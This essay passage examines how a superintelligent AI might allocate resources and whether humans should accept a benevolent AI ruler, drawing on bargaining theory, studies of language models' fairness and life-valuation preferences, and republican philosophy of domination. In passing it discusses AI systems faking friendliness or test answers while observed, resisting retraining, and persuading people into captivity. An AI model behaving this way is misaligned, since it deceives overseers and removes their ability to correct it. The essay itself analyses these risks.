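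The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), asked what two rational people would agree on. Each compares an agreement with what they would have without one, and Nash's answer is the division that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible. If they would both have nothing without an agreement, and Ann gets x units and Ben gets y, the product is

√x × √(2y) = √2 × √(x × y)

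This is largest when x and y are both 50. The 2 doesn't change where the maximum is, because it multiplies the product by √2 however the total is divided. That is useful for an AI that can't tell how much welfare people get from things.

But bargaining is impartial only if the starting point is. If Ann and Ben would keep 90 and 10 units without an agreement, no division of the 100 units could leave both better off, so the result is 90 and 10. If they could produce 10,000 units by cooperating, but would still have only 90 and 10 without an agreement, Nash's rule would give Ann about 5,230 and Ben about 4,770. Her old advantage would then make little difference. But if she also owned nine-tenths of the machines and would get 9,000 units without Ben's consent, the bargain would leave her with all 9,000.

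### Keeping what people had

An AI could also leave Ann with 90 units because they are hers. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received freely from someone who was entitled to it. On this view, the AI should not consider whether the resulting distribution is equal or does the most good.

Like the nightwatchman AIs proposed for space probes, this AI would be impartial in enforcing people's shares but not in setting them. Nozick also wanted past injustices corrected, which could be very disruptive if a superintelligence did so by tracing every title deed back to the first person who took the land by force.

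In the example, following existing claims produces the lowest total welfare and also leaves the worse-off person with the least. Someone could still prefer to follow them for other reasons, such as letting people make plans.

### Not knowing who you will be

One famous way to be impartial is to choose a rule without knowing which person you will be, but people who use this method disagree about which rule to choose.

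The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben would want the highest average welfare. A split of 33 and 67 units gives an average of 8.66, compared with 8.54 for equal shares and 8.16 for priority to the worse off. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society would refuse to gamble and would make the worst position as good as possible. They would therefore choose a split of 67 and 33, which guarantees a welfare of 8.2 instead of 5.8. Both methods ignore who anyone is, but they give opposite splits because they treat risk differently.

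The disagreement grows as people differ more. If one unit did as much for Ben as 99 did for Ann, maximizing total welfare would mean giving Ben 99 units, while equalizing welfare would mean giving him one. Nozick called a being like Ben a "utility monster". Humans probably don't differ this much, at least in what they get out of food and warmth. But an upload might live very well on a tiny amount of energy, and an AI using Bentham's rule might then give most of the energy to uploads.

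People would also have reasons to mislead the AI. Ben gains from seeming to enjoy everything enormously if the AI wants the greatest total wellbeing, and from seeming miserable if it gives priority to the worse off. Equal shares would remove this incentive, but people could still get more by copying themselves. If Ben were an upload and made nine copies of himself, an equal division among the eleven of them would leave Ann with 9 units.

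Abundance makes some of this less serious. If Ann and Ben had 100 million units to share, Ann would get at least 33 million under any of the impartial rules in the table, which might be far more than she needed. The choice of rule would still matter for land and positional goods.

### Asking models for a fair division

Nobody can observe a superintelligence allocating goods, but researchers have asked language models to do it. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) ten problems that an earlier study had given to people. Each problem listed a few goods and how much each person valued them, and the prompt asked for the fairest allocation. The researchers ran each problem 100 times on each model.

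One of their illustrations has three goods, say a boat, a piano and a bicycle. Cara values them at 45, 20 and 35, and Dan values them at 35, 40 and 25.

- The greatest total is 120. Cara gets the boat and the bicycle, worth 80 to her, and Dan gets the piano, worth 40 to him.
- To do the best for whoever ends up worse off, the AI gives Cara the boat (45) and Dan the piano and the bicycle (65).
- To make them exactly equal, it gives Cara the bicycle (35) and Dan the boat (35), and nobody gets the piano.

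Perfect equality is rather unattractive here, since Cara and Dan would both be better off under the previous division. Cara would also rather have Dan's boat, so the division isn't envy-free. A division is envy-free when nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

People in the earlier study often tried to make everyone about equally well off. The models rarely did, unless the most equal division was also envy-free. Some problems included money that could have reduced the inequality, but only GPT-4o made much use of it. Claude chose envy-free divisions in 51.1% of its answers, compared with 43.8% for people. This was mainly because Claude tended to give everyone their favourite item and throw the rest away if necessary.

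But when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of divisions and asked which was fairest, GPT-4o and Claude consistently picked the most equal one. Perhaps they could recognise an equal division but had trouble working one out. When the models weren't asked to be fair, they chose the division with the greatest total benefit. So the same model could look utilitarian or egalitarian, depending on the prompt.

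The models' answers also changed when the prompt made the model one of those sharing the goods, whereas people's answers didn't change significantly. This counts against the zookeeper comparison, because a zookeeper doesn't want the apes' food, but a superintelligence would have many uses for the energy it was dividing.

People's judgments of fairness also change with how the question is framed and whether they can see everyone's share, according to earlier research described in *Fair Like Us?* (2026). The paper compares models' judgments of their own shares with those of people in the same position.

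### Two patients and one kidney

Some goods can't be divided. Writers on medical ethics have proposed several principles for these cases, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) lists maximising benefit, equal treatment and giving priority to the worst off. These closely resemble the rules for Ann and Ben. When there is only one kidney, a coin flip comes closest to equal shares.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to choose between the two patients in each of 14 pairs, and ran the full set 60 times with each model. Each profile gave the patient's age (18, 32, 55 or 90), number of alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis, and number of dependents. Human participants had already judged the same pairs.

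The models mostly agreed with people that the kidney should go to the younger patient or the lighter drinker. When patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. Haiku's choice is hard to justify on any principle.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority's choice, while the share for individual models ranged from 0.2% to 6%. If those rates held over 1,000 such decisions, people would give about 173 kidneys to the less popular patient, and Llama 3.3, the most uniform model, would give two. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, even when the prompt included that option.

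This matters a lot if one AI makes all the decisions. A heavy drinker who faces many human panels will sometimes find a sympathetic one, but he might lose every time under a single AI with a slight but consistent leaning against drinkers. The AI would be impartial in the sense that it treats like cases alike, but a patient who kept losing might reasonably prefer a coin toss.

### Exchange rates for lives

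The best-known evidence that models favour some people over others comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models. Each prompt gave two of these descriptions, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required the answer A or B. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, since some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

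They then gave each outcome a score μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the following formula matched the model's answers as closely as possible:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, using the bell curve. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%. The scores fit the models' choices better as the models became more capable. No set of scores would fit haphazard choices well. The largest models hardly ever preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

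To compare lives, they used outcomes such as saving N people of a given nationality from a terminal illness, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, but b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Saving one Japanese person then scores the same as saving about ten Americans, because ln(10) is about 2.3. That is roughly what they found for GPT-4o, which also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. If asked directly whether it has any such preference, it might well answer no.

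The ratio is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. When a is the same for both countries, the ratio is e raised to the power of (the gap in b ÷ a). If a model barely distinguished between saving ten people and saving a hundred, a might be only 0.1, and a gap of 0.23 would produce the same ratio of ten to one. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one nationality, or that the number of people saved has little effect on its preferences.

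### Does the ranking survive a change of wording?

Soon after the paper appeared, a reader reran part of the experiment and suggested that the models had misunderstood the question. If someone asks which of two pieces of news you would rather hear, choosing one doesn't kill the people in the other. The reader therefore stated both groups' fates in each option, so that saving the Japanese patients explicitly meant letting the Americans die, and vice versa. In this rerun, GPT-4o's rate was 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life with the original wording and 1.7 with the new wording.

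The lead researcher replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world, so he would expect a different question to get a different answer. He also said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it makes the original result less alarming, because an AI in charge of medicine would presumably know that the other patients would die and would think before choosing.

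Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the ranking came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint. It chose "no preference" every time. When they removed that option, the model again favoured some countries over others.

Other models also often give neutral answers when they are allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 language models answered "equal preference" or "depends" between 48% and 100% of the time when questions about their values allowed those answers.

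These results rule out the idea that GPT-4o is determined to save Japanese people at Americans' expense, but they don't quite show that it treats everyone equally. An AI with one dose of medicine and two patients has no neutral option. If it were indifferent, it would choose each patient about half the time, and GPT-4o apparently didn't. Someone who always breaks ties in favour of the same nationality is hardly impartial, even if they sincerely say they have no preference.

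Wording also affects other kinds of advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes seven models whose recommendations shifted when the same odds appeared as losses instead of gains. The average shift was just as large with conversational prompts as with fixed templates. Repeating a question in the same words also changed some answers, but fewer than reframing it did.

### Newer models, race and status

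In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium repeated the exchange-rate experiment on newer models and found that the national ranking mostly didn't carry over (*LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, 2025). GPT-5 weighted deaths in different countries almost equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued Nigerians, its most favoured nationality, only 33% more than the French, its least favoured. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked Americans first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the pattern in GPT-4o.

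Other differences were larger. Most of the models that arctotherium tested valued white people's lives well below those of other races, and GPT-5 valued them at about a twentieth as much. All of the models preferred saving women to men, though Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the only one that valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex.

The blog is openly opinionated. The blogger couldn't afford to let the models reason before they answered, which probably exaggerates the ratios. The results also depend on the measure. When the outcomes were extra years of healthy life, Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white people about half as much as others, a much smaller gap than when the outcomes were cures for a terminal illness. When the outcomes were deaths, it ranked Middle Easterners below white people, although many of the answers on that measure were unusable.

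The results for immigration status suggest that the models were partly reacting to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first, valuing them more than 40 times as highly as native-born Americans. It ranked "illegal aliens" second from last, although the two terms describe largely the same people. If the model placed a fixed value on these people's lives, the two rankings would be similar.

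The most useful test for step four would vary only a person's wealth. These experiments come closest to that by ranking particular individuals. In the ranking by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o valued a middle-class American's wellbeing above Oprah Winfrey's or Elon Musk's, and its own wellbeing above all three. In arctotherium's version, Grok 4 Fast valued Musk about as much as a middle-class American, even though he owned the company that made it. These rankings show no sign of special loyalty to billionaires. But Winfrey and Musk are also famous and politically controversial, and the models may have been responding to that.

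### From chatbots to a superintelligence

All the models in these studies are much weaker than a superintelligence would be, and most are well behind the best models available now. The experiments can detect a tendency that training has produced, but they can't show whether a later system will have the same one.

Training can change such tendencies fairly easily, at least for now. Dickerson and colleagues found that a little extra training on human decisions brought models' kidney allocation choices closer to people's. It also made the models more willing to express indecision, though not in quite the same cases as people. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, including on questions outside the training set. Tendencies can also change a lot from one model generation to the next, as they did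 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended it.

The kidney allocations in these prompts were also hypothetical, and a model that picks option A in a single word might act differently if it controlled a hospital and had time to look at the records. A more capable system might realise that it was taking a test and give whatever answer its makers wanted.

*Utility Engineering* found that more capable models had more consistent preferences, and that those preferences were more similar across models. If this continued, a superintelligence might apply one rule very reliably, and a rival AI would be less likely to disagree with it. But a consistent rule can still be unfair, since an AI could consistently give Ben 99 units out of 100.

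More capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't mean that current models actively resist retraining. If a superintelligence did resist, whatever leanings it had then could become permanent. It might end every advantage the rich have now and still give people unequal shares because of their nationality or age, and nobody could correct it.

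## Where people differ from zoo animals

Apes can't retrain their keeper, and one day people may not be able to retrain a superintelligence. But unlike apes, people are building their keeper, can talk to it, and can anticipate its arrival. Some differences between people and zoo animals make the zoo comparison look too gloomy, while others suggest that a comfortable captivity would be worse for people than it is for apes.

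### Ants with human servants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the usual comparison in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* to explore how much it might help people to have some say in what an AI wants. He supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve their wishes, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans.

In the first memoir, the humans do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. Then the ants start dying in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease, so they don't know what to do, and they aren't especially troubled.

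In the second scenario, the humans can act more freely, and killing anteaters gives them deep satisfaction. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the anteaters next to ant colonies and spear them, sometimes after they have eaten many ants. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards because they have no concept of a farm.

Tighter rules prevent the farms but also most of the help. Humans who are only allowed to do the familiar jobs identify a deadly fungus in their spare time, but don't use what they learn to save the colonies. Humans who are only allowed to give information can tell the ants where a predator is but can't explain infection. If humans are only allowed to act in ways that ants recognise, they can steer a sick ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal.

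The ants do better in the last two memoirs. In one, the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, but the humans may do anything else to protect it. They fill Mars with laboratories and start preventing volcanic eruptions, while the ants never learn what a planet is. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

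The sacred Ant Hill is probably the best result for survival, but it would disappoint anyone hoping that AI will end human hierarchies. A rule against changing the ant hill would presumably also protect the difference between the workers and the queen, who is looked after even though she doesn't give orders. Similarly, an AI that treated human society as sacred might defend it from asteroids for a billion years without ever changing who owns what shares.

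Conitzer doesn't claim to have covered every kind of alignment. He also assumes a huge gap in understanding between people and a superintelligence. If a superintelligence instead knew each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study, people could still follow its reasons with some effort. He doubts the gap will stay that small, partly because humans appeared so recently that it would be surprising if they were already close to the limit of intelligence.

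People also have very general concepts, an advantage over ants that the memoirs don't fully capture. Unlike an ant, a person can ask for "good health, by whatever method works". This request would allow the antifungal, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the farms, because an AI could satisfy a general request in a way that nobody who understood it would accept.

If moral realism is true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence might discover those facts without needing good instructions. Conitzer points out that people might not like what it found. For example, the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

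Being an AI's maker helps, but less than one might hope. Developers create a modern AI by running a training process that searches for a network that scores well on their tests. They don't write it line by line, and they only partly understand how it works. Most people don't work for an AI company, so they won't be makers even in this sense.

### Bred rather than evolved

Humans and gorillas both evolved by natural selection, which tends to favour animals that put themselves and their relatives first. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that people wrongly expect AI to share this selfishness. Intelligence alone doesn't create a desire to dominate, and a very intelligent machine might do nothing.

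Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, disagrees. He argues that companies and armies are competing to build the most useful AIs and that the market discards the losers, which is a form of natural selection. Human Progress accepts that selection can act on software but thinks domestication is a better comparison. Dog breeders have selected against aggression for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendly. AI companies likewise retrain a chatbot that insults its users.

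The domestication argument weakens the gorilla comparison, but a passage from Darwin that Human Progress quotes in support of the argument shows a problem with it: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." Breeders select dogs for friendly behaviour, and most of the resulting dogs really are friendly because dogs are bad at pretending. A superintelligence could be very good at pretending, so training that rewards friendly answers might produce an AI that cares about people, or one that gives friendly answers only while people are checking.

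The other problem is that domestication requires control over reproduction, and an animal that chooses its own mates is going feral. Human Progress says AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. But in *Building an unpopular world* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes AI companies as racing towards the point where AI starts improving itself. Once AIs design their own successors, people will have much less control over those successors.

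Even a perfectly tame first generation of AIs might not be enough unless it also wanted its successors to be tame. An AI could also take over without an inherited urge to dominate, because it might need the energy for something else.

### Would a cleverer mind care more?

The primatologist Jane Goodall spent decades studying chimpanzees and campaigning for them. Some optimists take her as a sign that a superintelligence might look after people, since a much more intelligent species produced someone who devoted her life to a less intelligent one.

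Sceptics reply that chimps still have few rights. They also doubt that Goodall's unusual intelligence was why she cared about chimps, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists.

One optimist answers that people have limited attention and have to choose what to care about. Goodall could campaign for chimps, but she couldn't secure their rights everywhere and forever. A superintelligence could do that and still have plenty of attention for everything else.

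Suppose someone would like to support a hundred causes but can attend to only ten, and chimps rank fiftieth. With ten times as much attention, that person would get to the chimps. But if cheap palm oil ranks third, and producing it means clearing the forest where the chimps live, extra attention won't help them, because the person prefers the oil. A more capable person might even clear the forest faster.

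Greater intelligence would help people only if neglect were the main danger. If a superintelligence had goals that conflicted with human welfare, greater intelligence would make it better at achieving them. The optimist's argument shows that a superintelligence *could* protect people, which hardly anyone denies.

A better argument for optimism is that an AI might get some of its values from humans. Humans share about 98% of their DNA with chimps, and a superintelligence might get a large part of its training data, and perhaps its basic design, from humans. Nobody knows how large a part, since AIs may generate much of the later data themselves. This could give an AI some human kindness, but it would come from human writing rather than from high intelligence.

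Goodall's kind of care also has little to do with equality. She wanted chimps to be safe, and nobody expects a conservationist to make sure the lowest-ranking male gets as many mates as the highest.

### Talking to the keeper

A superintelligence could ask all eight billion people what they wanted and listen to their answers, whereas Nuremberg Zoo couldn't ask its baboons whether they would rather have contraceptives or a cull. This would greatly help a keeper who cares but doesn't know what is best. It could learn that one person regards uploading as death and another is eager to try it, and treat them differently.

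Bargaining is less useful, because people may have little to offer once machines do their work better. They could sign a contract before then, but contracts usually work because courts can punish whoever breaks them. If no court can punish a superintelligence, it will keep its promise only if it wants to. A truly honest AI might do so for a million years, but its willingness to sign wouldn't show that it was honest, because a dishonest AI would sign the same contract.

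Language also gives the AI a way to influence people. A human can take a gorilla's forest by force but can't persuade the gorilla to give it up. People can talk each other into bad contracts, religious cults and wars, and a superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive. It might even be able to persuade people to vote for their own captivity. So language makes a caring AI much better for people than a zookeeper is for apes, but it also makes an uncaring AI somewhat more dangerous.

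Speech may be most valuable to people before a superintelligence exists, because they can discuss with one another whether to build one. The ancestors of today's gorillas couldn't have a similar discussion before humans evolved.

### Knowing about the fence

Unlike a well-fed ape, presumably, a person kept in a zoo would wonder whether its owners might sell the land next year. Sparrow thinks people who knew they depended on an AI in this way would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them. He also thinks they would find it harder to plan their lives while worrying about how the AI might react.

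Sparrow borrows the "eyeball test" from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher. In a free society, people can look each other in the eye even if one is rich and the other poor, because neither can interfere in the other's life at will. They don't need to flatter anyone. Sparrow says people couldn't have this relationship with a superintelligence, since they wouldn't be its equals.

To detect unfreedom, the test relies on people having an accurate sense of who has power over them. The test would fail under Tegmark's protector god, an AI that hides so well that many people doubt it exists. People there would look each other in the eye and feel free, but they would be just as much in the AI's power as if they knew about it. Conitzer's ants, who have never heard of Mars, wouldn't know that anybody had set up laboratories there on their behalf.

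For this reason, people would probably find plenty of food and space a poorer substitute for freedom than apes would. Captivity might still be bearable, since billions of people already believe that an all-powerful being watches over them, and many find that comforting.

### Who checks the keeper

A superintelligence that had taken control might answer to no one, whereas zoos and their staff answer to other people. Copenhagen Zoo had to explain to much of the world why it killed Marius the giraffe. Managers at Nuremberg's zoo consulted the city before killing twelve baboons and then faced a criminal complaint. A zookeeper can also lose a job, and a zoo can lose its visitors.

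This is a reason to worry, although the checks on zoos are weaker than they look. They didn't save the twelve baboons, and none of them gives the animals any power. People who dislike what a zoo does can protest, sue or stay away, but the animals depend on those people caring enough to do it.

Public pressure doesn't always make a zoo better for its animals, either. London Zoo chose the baboons for Monkey Hill partly to please visitors, with terrible results. A superintelligence with nobody to please would at least not face that pressure.

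An animal in a badly run zoo can sometimes get help from outsiders who are as powerful as the keeper. People living under one superintelligence might have no such outsiders. A rival AI could play that role if it cared about people, or if the first AI feared that it did.

### Why a kind master is still a master

In republican political philosophy, being subject to another's power to interfere at will is called "domination", even if the power is never used. (It isn't the same as an animal's dominance, which concerns rank within a group.) In Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

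1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference affects choices that the other could otherwise make.

Interference is arbitrary in this sense if the person interfering doesn't have to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. A judge who fines someone under a law that citizens can challenge isn't dominating them, but a king who could fine anyone he disliked dominates all his subjects, including those he never fines. Pettit compares such subjects to a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes but still holds the reins.

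Sparrow applies this to a friendly superintelligence. A reply by the philosopher Morgan Luck, *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024), sets out the argument in numbered premises, which come to roughly this:

1. People should want freedom.
2. If so, they should not want to live under anything that dominates them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

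The argument depends most on its third premise, which Sparrow defends against several replies. One is that a friendly AI would only interfere for people's own good. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Another is that the AI could ask people what they want before acting. That would be an improvement, but citizens of a free country can also ultimately overthrow a government that ignores them, and nobody expects to be able to overthrow a superintelligence.

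A third reply is that developers could build an AI that is incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow admits that this stretches republican ideas to their limits. He thinks people would still be in the AI's power if it merely never *wanted* to harm them, but they might be free if it *couldn't* want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a mind with such limits would count as an agent. Fixing the AI's aims forever would also be risky, because people's idea of their interests might change while the AI's idea of those interests stayed the same.

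The point about agency seems weak. As Luck observes, most people cannot really want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

A more basic objection to Sparrow is that nobody has ever been completely free in this sense. If enough of a person's neighbours banded together, they could do almost anything to that person, whatever the law said. Pettit can answer that domination comes in degrees, and neighbours who would have to organise a mob have much less power than a king. But by that standard a superintelligence would dominate people about as much as anything could, so the objection does little to weaken Sparrow's argument.

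### A friendly God

Luck replies by applying the same argument to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life at will, and people couldn't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. God's goodness would make no difference, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should hope that God doesn't exist.

Some atheists would agree, since they find the idea of a permanent heavenly ruler unpleasant. But many people who doubt that God exists would still like a perfectly good God to exist. If they are right to want this, one of the premises must be false.

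Luck considers whether God might be an exception to the third premise, and concludes that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God at least as well as to an AI. He therefore rejects the first premise. He says we should want to be "optimally free", which means free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons.

He supports this with two possible futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives humanity wonderful technology, and people slowly become decadent and fearful. They decide to protect their luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates people.

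Luck also mentions the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some power to dominate their children. A society could take away all of that power only by giving up things that matter more to children, such as good care and closeness with their parents.

Strictly speaking, the first premise still looks true despite Luck's reply, since people should want to be free, just as they should want to be healthy. The second premise fails, because people can want something and still accept things that reduce it. Someone who wants to be healthy may still take a job that is slightly bad for their back. Luck's change to the first premise has the same effect, since it also treats freedom as one good among others. He doesn't dispute the third premise, so he and Sparrow agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but disagree about whether that could be worth it.

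Luck's examples support this conclusion less strongly than he suggests. The aliens benefit when the AI stops the attack, so that example gives a reason to want humanity to have a master for other beings' sake. It doesn't show that having a master is good for the people who have one. Children do benefit from their parents' power, but they grow up, and a court can remove them from a cruel parent before then. Luck accepts that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are.

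God is also a safer master than an AI. Luck uses Richard Swinburne's account, in which God is perfectly good because God knows which action is best and has no irrational impulses. The same reasoning applies to an AI only if moral realism is true and knowing what is right is enough to make the AI do it. Otherwise the AI is good only if its training went well. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

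### One master instead of many

According to the argument about abundance, differences in wealth and status between people will stop mattering. If Sparrow is right about domination, a superintelligent keeper could bring this about by holding far more power over everyone than people hold over one another.

Thomas Hobbes described something similar in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that subjects are equal before their sovereign, as servants are before their master. Some shine more than others when the sovereign isn't there, but in his presence they shine "no more than the stars" in the presence of the sun.

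Suppose the ten people in a village are ranked from first to tenth, and each can interfere at will in the lives of everyone ranked below them. The number of masters a person has then ranges from none at the top to nine at the bottom. A superintelligence could arrive in this village in several ways.

| Arrangement | Masters of the top villager | Masters of the bottom villager | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
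| No AI | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| AI that leaves the order alone | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| AI that protects villagers from each other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top villager commands the AI and levels the rest | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

An AI that protects the villagers from each other fits the comforting version of the zoo comparison. The top villager loses under this arrangement, but the bottom villager has one master instead of nine and probably gains. If the AI leaves the old hierarchy in place, everyone becomes less free, however much food it delivers.

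Counting masters leaves out how much power each one has. By the count alone, the best arrangement is the one where the top villager commands the AI, though the other nine have little reason to welcome it. Nine neighbours who can each order someone to fetch water may be easier to live with than one master who never sleeps and can read every message. The villager at the bottom can hope that a bully grows old, or befriend the other villagers and resist, but neither would work against a superintelligence.

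"Nobody has more power than anybody else" could be true among the villagers but false once the AI is counted. Whether that counts as equality depends on what people disliked about inequality. It would satisfy someone who hated seeing a neighbour with a bigger house, but it might not satisfy someone who hated taking orders.

### The case for accepting a keeper

Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as wanting people to be "the family pet", with someone to look after them all the time. Some reasons to accept a keeper are more serious than wanting an easy life.

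About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence could probably cure. It could also prevent wars, including a nuclear war that might kill billions. Sparrow says the benefits would have to be spectacular to justify giving up human freedom, but these might be. He doesn't rule out that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he wants them to recognise the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

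Many people also have less freedom to lose than Sparrow's argument assumes. In a closed autocracy, citizens already live under a ruler whose power they can't contest. If an impartial AI replaced that ruler, it would never take bribes or torture opponents. Even in democracies, some people live in fear of a violent partner or a vindictive boss. A keeper that reliably protected people from each other could leave them with more choices in practice, even though republicans would call them unfree.

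Pettit once wrote that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommends. Luck thinks the remark counts somewhat against Sparrow, although he allows that Pettit may only have been stressing how badly humans handle power.

In San Francisco, the idea of letting an AI take charge is called "handover" (Teslo 2026, *Handing over humanity*). The piece opens with an employee of a large AI company telling Teslo that he expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone. He would prefer a different outcome, but he likes this one much better than the one he fears most, which is everybody dying. Teslo also quotes Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction.

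Alexander's condition matters because much of the case for handover assumes the AI is already known to be good. Under that assumption, refusing its help would mean letting people die of cancer so that humans could stay in charge. But if people aren't sure the AI is good, they may be handing power to a bad ruler they can never remove.

### The case against

Teslo thinks this vision sounds much better than it is. People would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a future, or when most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to live in it. She also doubts that people would still be useful to one another and is unsure what would happen to their relationships.

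According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), Teslo also argues that people who gave up oversight couldn't know whether the AI would stay on their side. She adds that a permanent handover would take the choice away from later generations as well as from the people who made it.

The point about later generations is probably the strongest. If everyone alive voted for an AI ruler, the vote would express their freedom, but their great-grandchildren could never hold another vote. Nozick and other philosophers have disagreed about whether people may sell themselves into slavery, but hardly anybody thinks they may sell their descendants.

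The objection about usefulness is less convincing as an argument against a keeper specifically, because if machines do all the work, people will have trouble feeling useful whether an AI or a parliament is in charge. People may also find other ways to matter to each other, since friends don't value each other mainly for their economic output.

Teslo also has some evidence that the public agrees with her. In November 2026, she reported a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies describe as successes.

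| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

These large majorities oppose an outcome that some AI researchers consider good. The poll doesn't show whether people would be wrong to refuse it. Respondents had to imagine a world that nobody has lived in, and they may have taken "run by AI" to mean anything from a benevolent ruler to a frustrating bureaucracy. They might also answer differently if the alternative were a dictator or a deadly disease. But the poll is strong evidence against the assumption that the public has quietly consented.

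Teslo adds that Anthropic's head of alignment has put the chance of human extinction above 10%. She objects that AI developers are asking people to accept that risk for a future they don't want. Luck similarly argues that most people will board a plane despite a small chance of a crash, but nobody should board if the best they can hope for is a hijacking.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Score life today at 100 and extinction at 0, and suppose that building a superintelligence brings a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of life under a kind keeper. The gamble is worth taking only if

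0.9 × (value of life under the keeper) > 100

so that life has to be worth more than 111, or at least 11% better than life today. Someone who expects to live for thousands of years in perfect health might easily score it at 1,000. Someone who agrees with Sparrow might score it at 80, and then no reduction in the risk of extinction would make the gamble worthwhile. (The calculation leaves out future generations and whatever other dangers people would face without a superintelligence.)

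It isn't clear how many people in AI favour handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, but this is one writer's guess. Amodei denied that he or Anthropic does. Williams thinks it is reasonable to suspect that they do, given what Amodei and other Anthropic leaders have written.

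People who want to avoid a master could try to keep the power to switch the AI off, but somebody has to control the switch. If a company's board controls it, the board may end up dominating everyone else, as a zoo's owners dominate its animals. A republican would want courts and voters to control the switch, so that citizens could contest its use. That would require an AI that accepts being switched off and a government that stays accountable after it no longer needs its citizens' work.

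Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, suggests using AIs to monitor other AIs so that humans can stay in control. According to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Barak also thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, opposes handing control to AI, but says that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. Sparrow reaches much the same view from the value of freedom alone, and would hold it even if somebody could guarantee that the AI would be kind.
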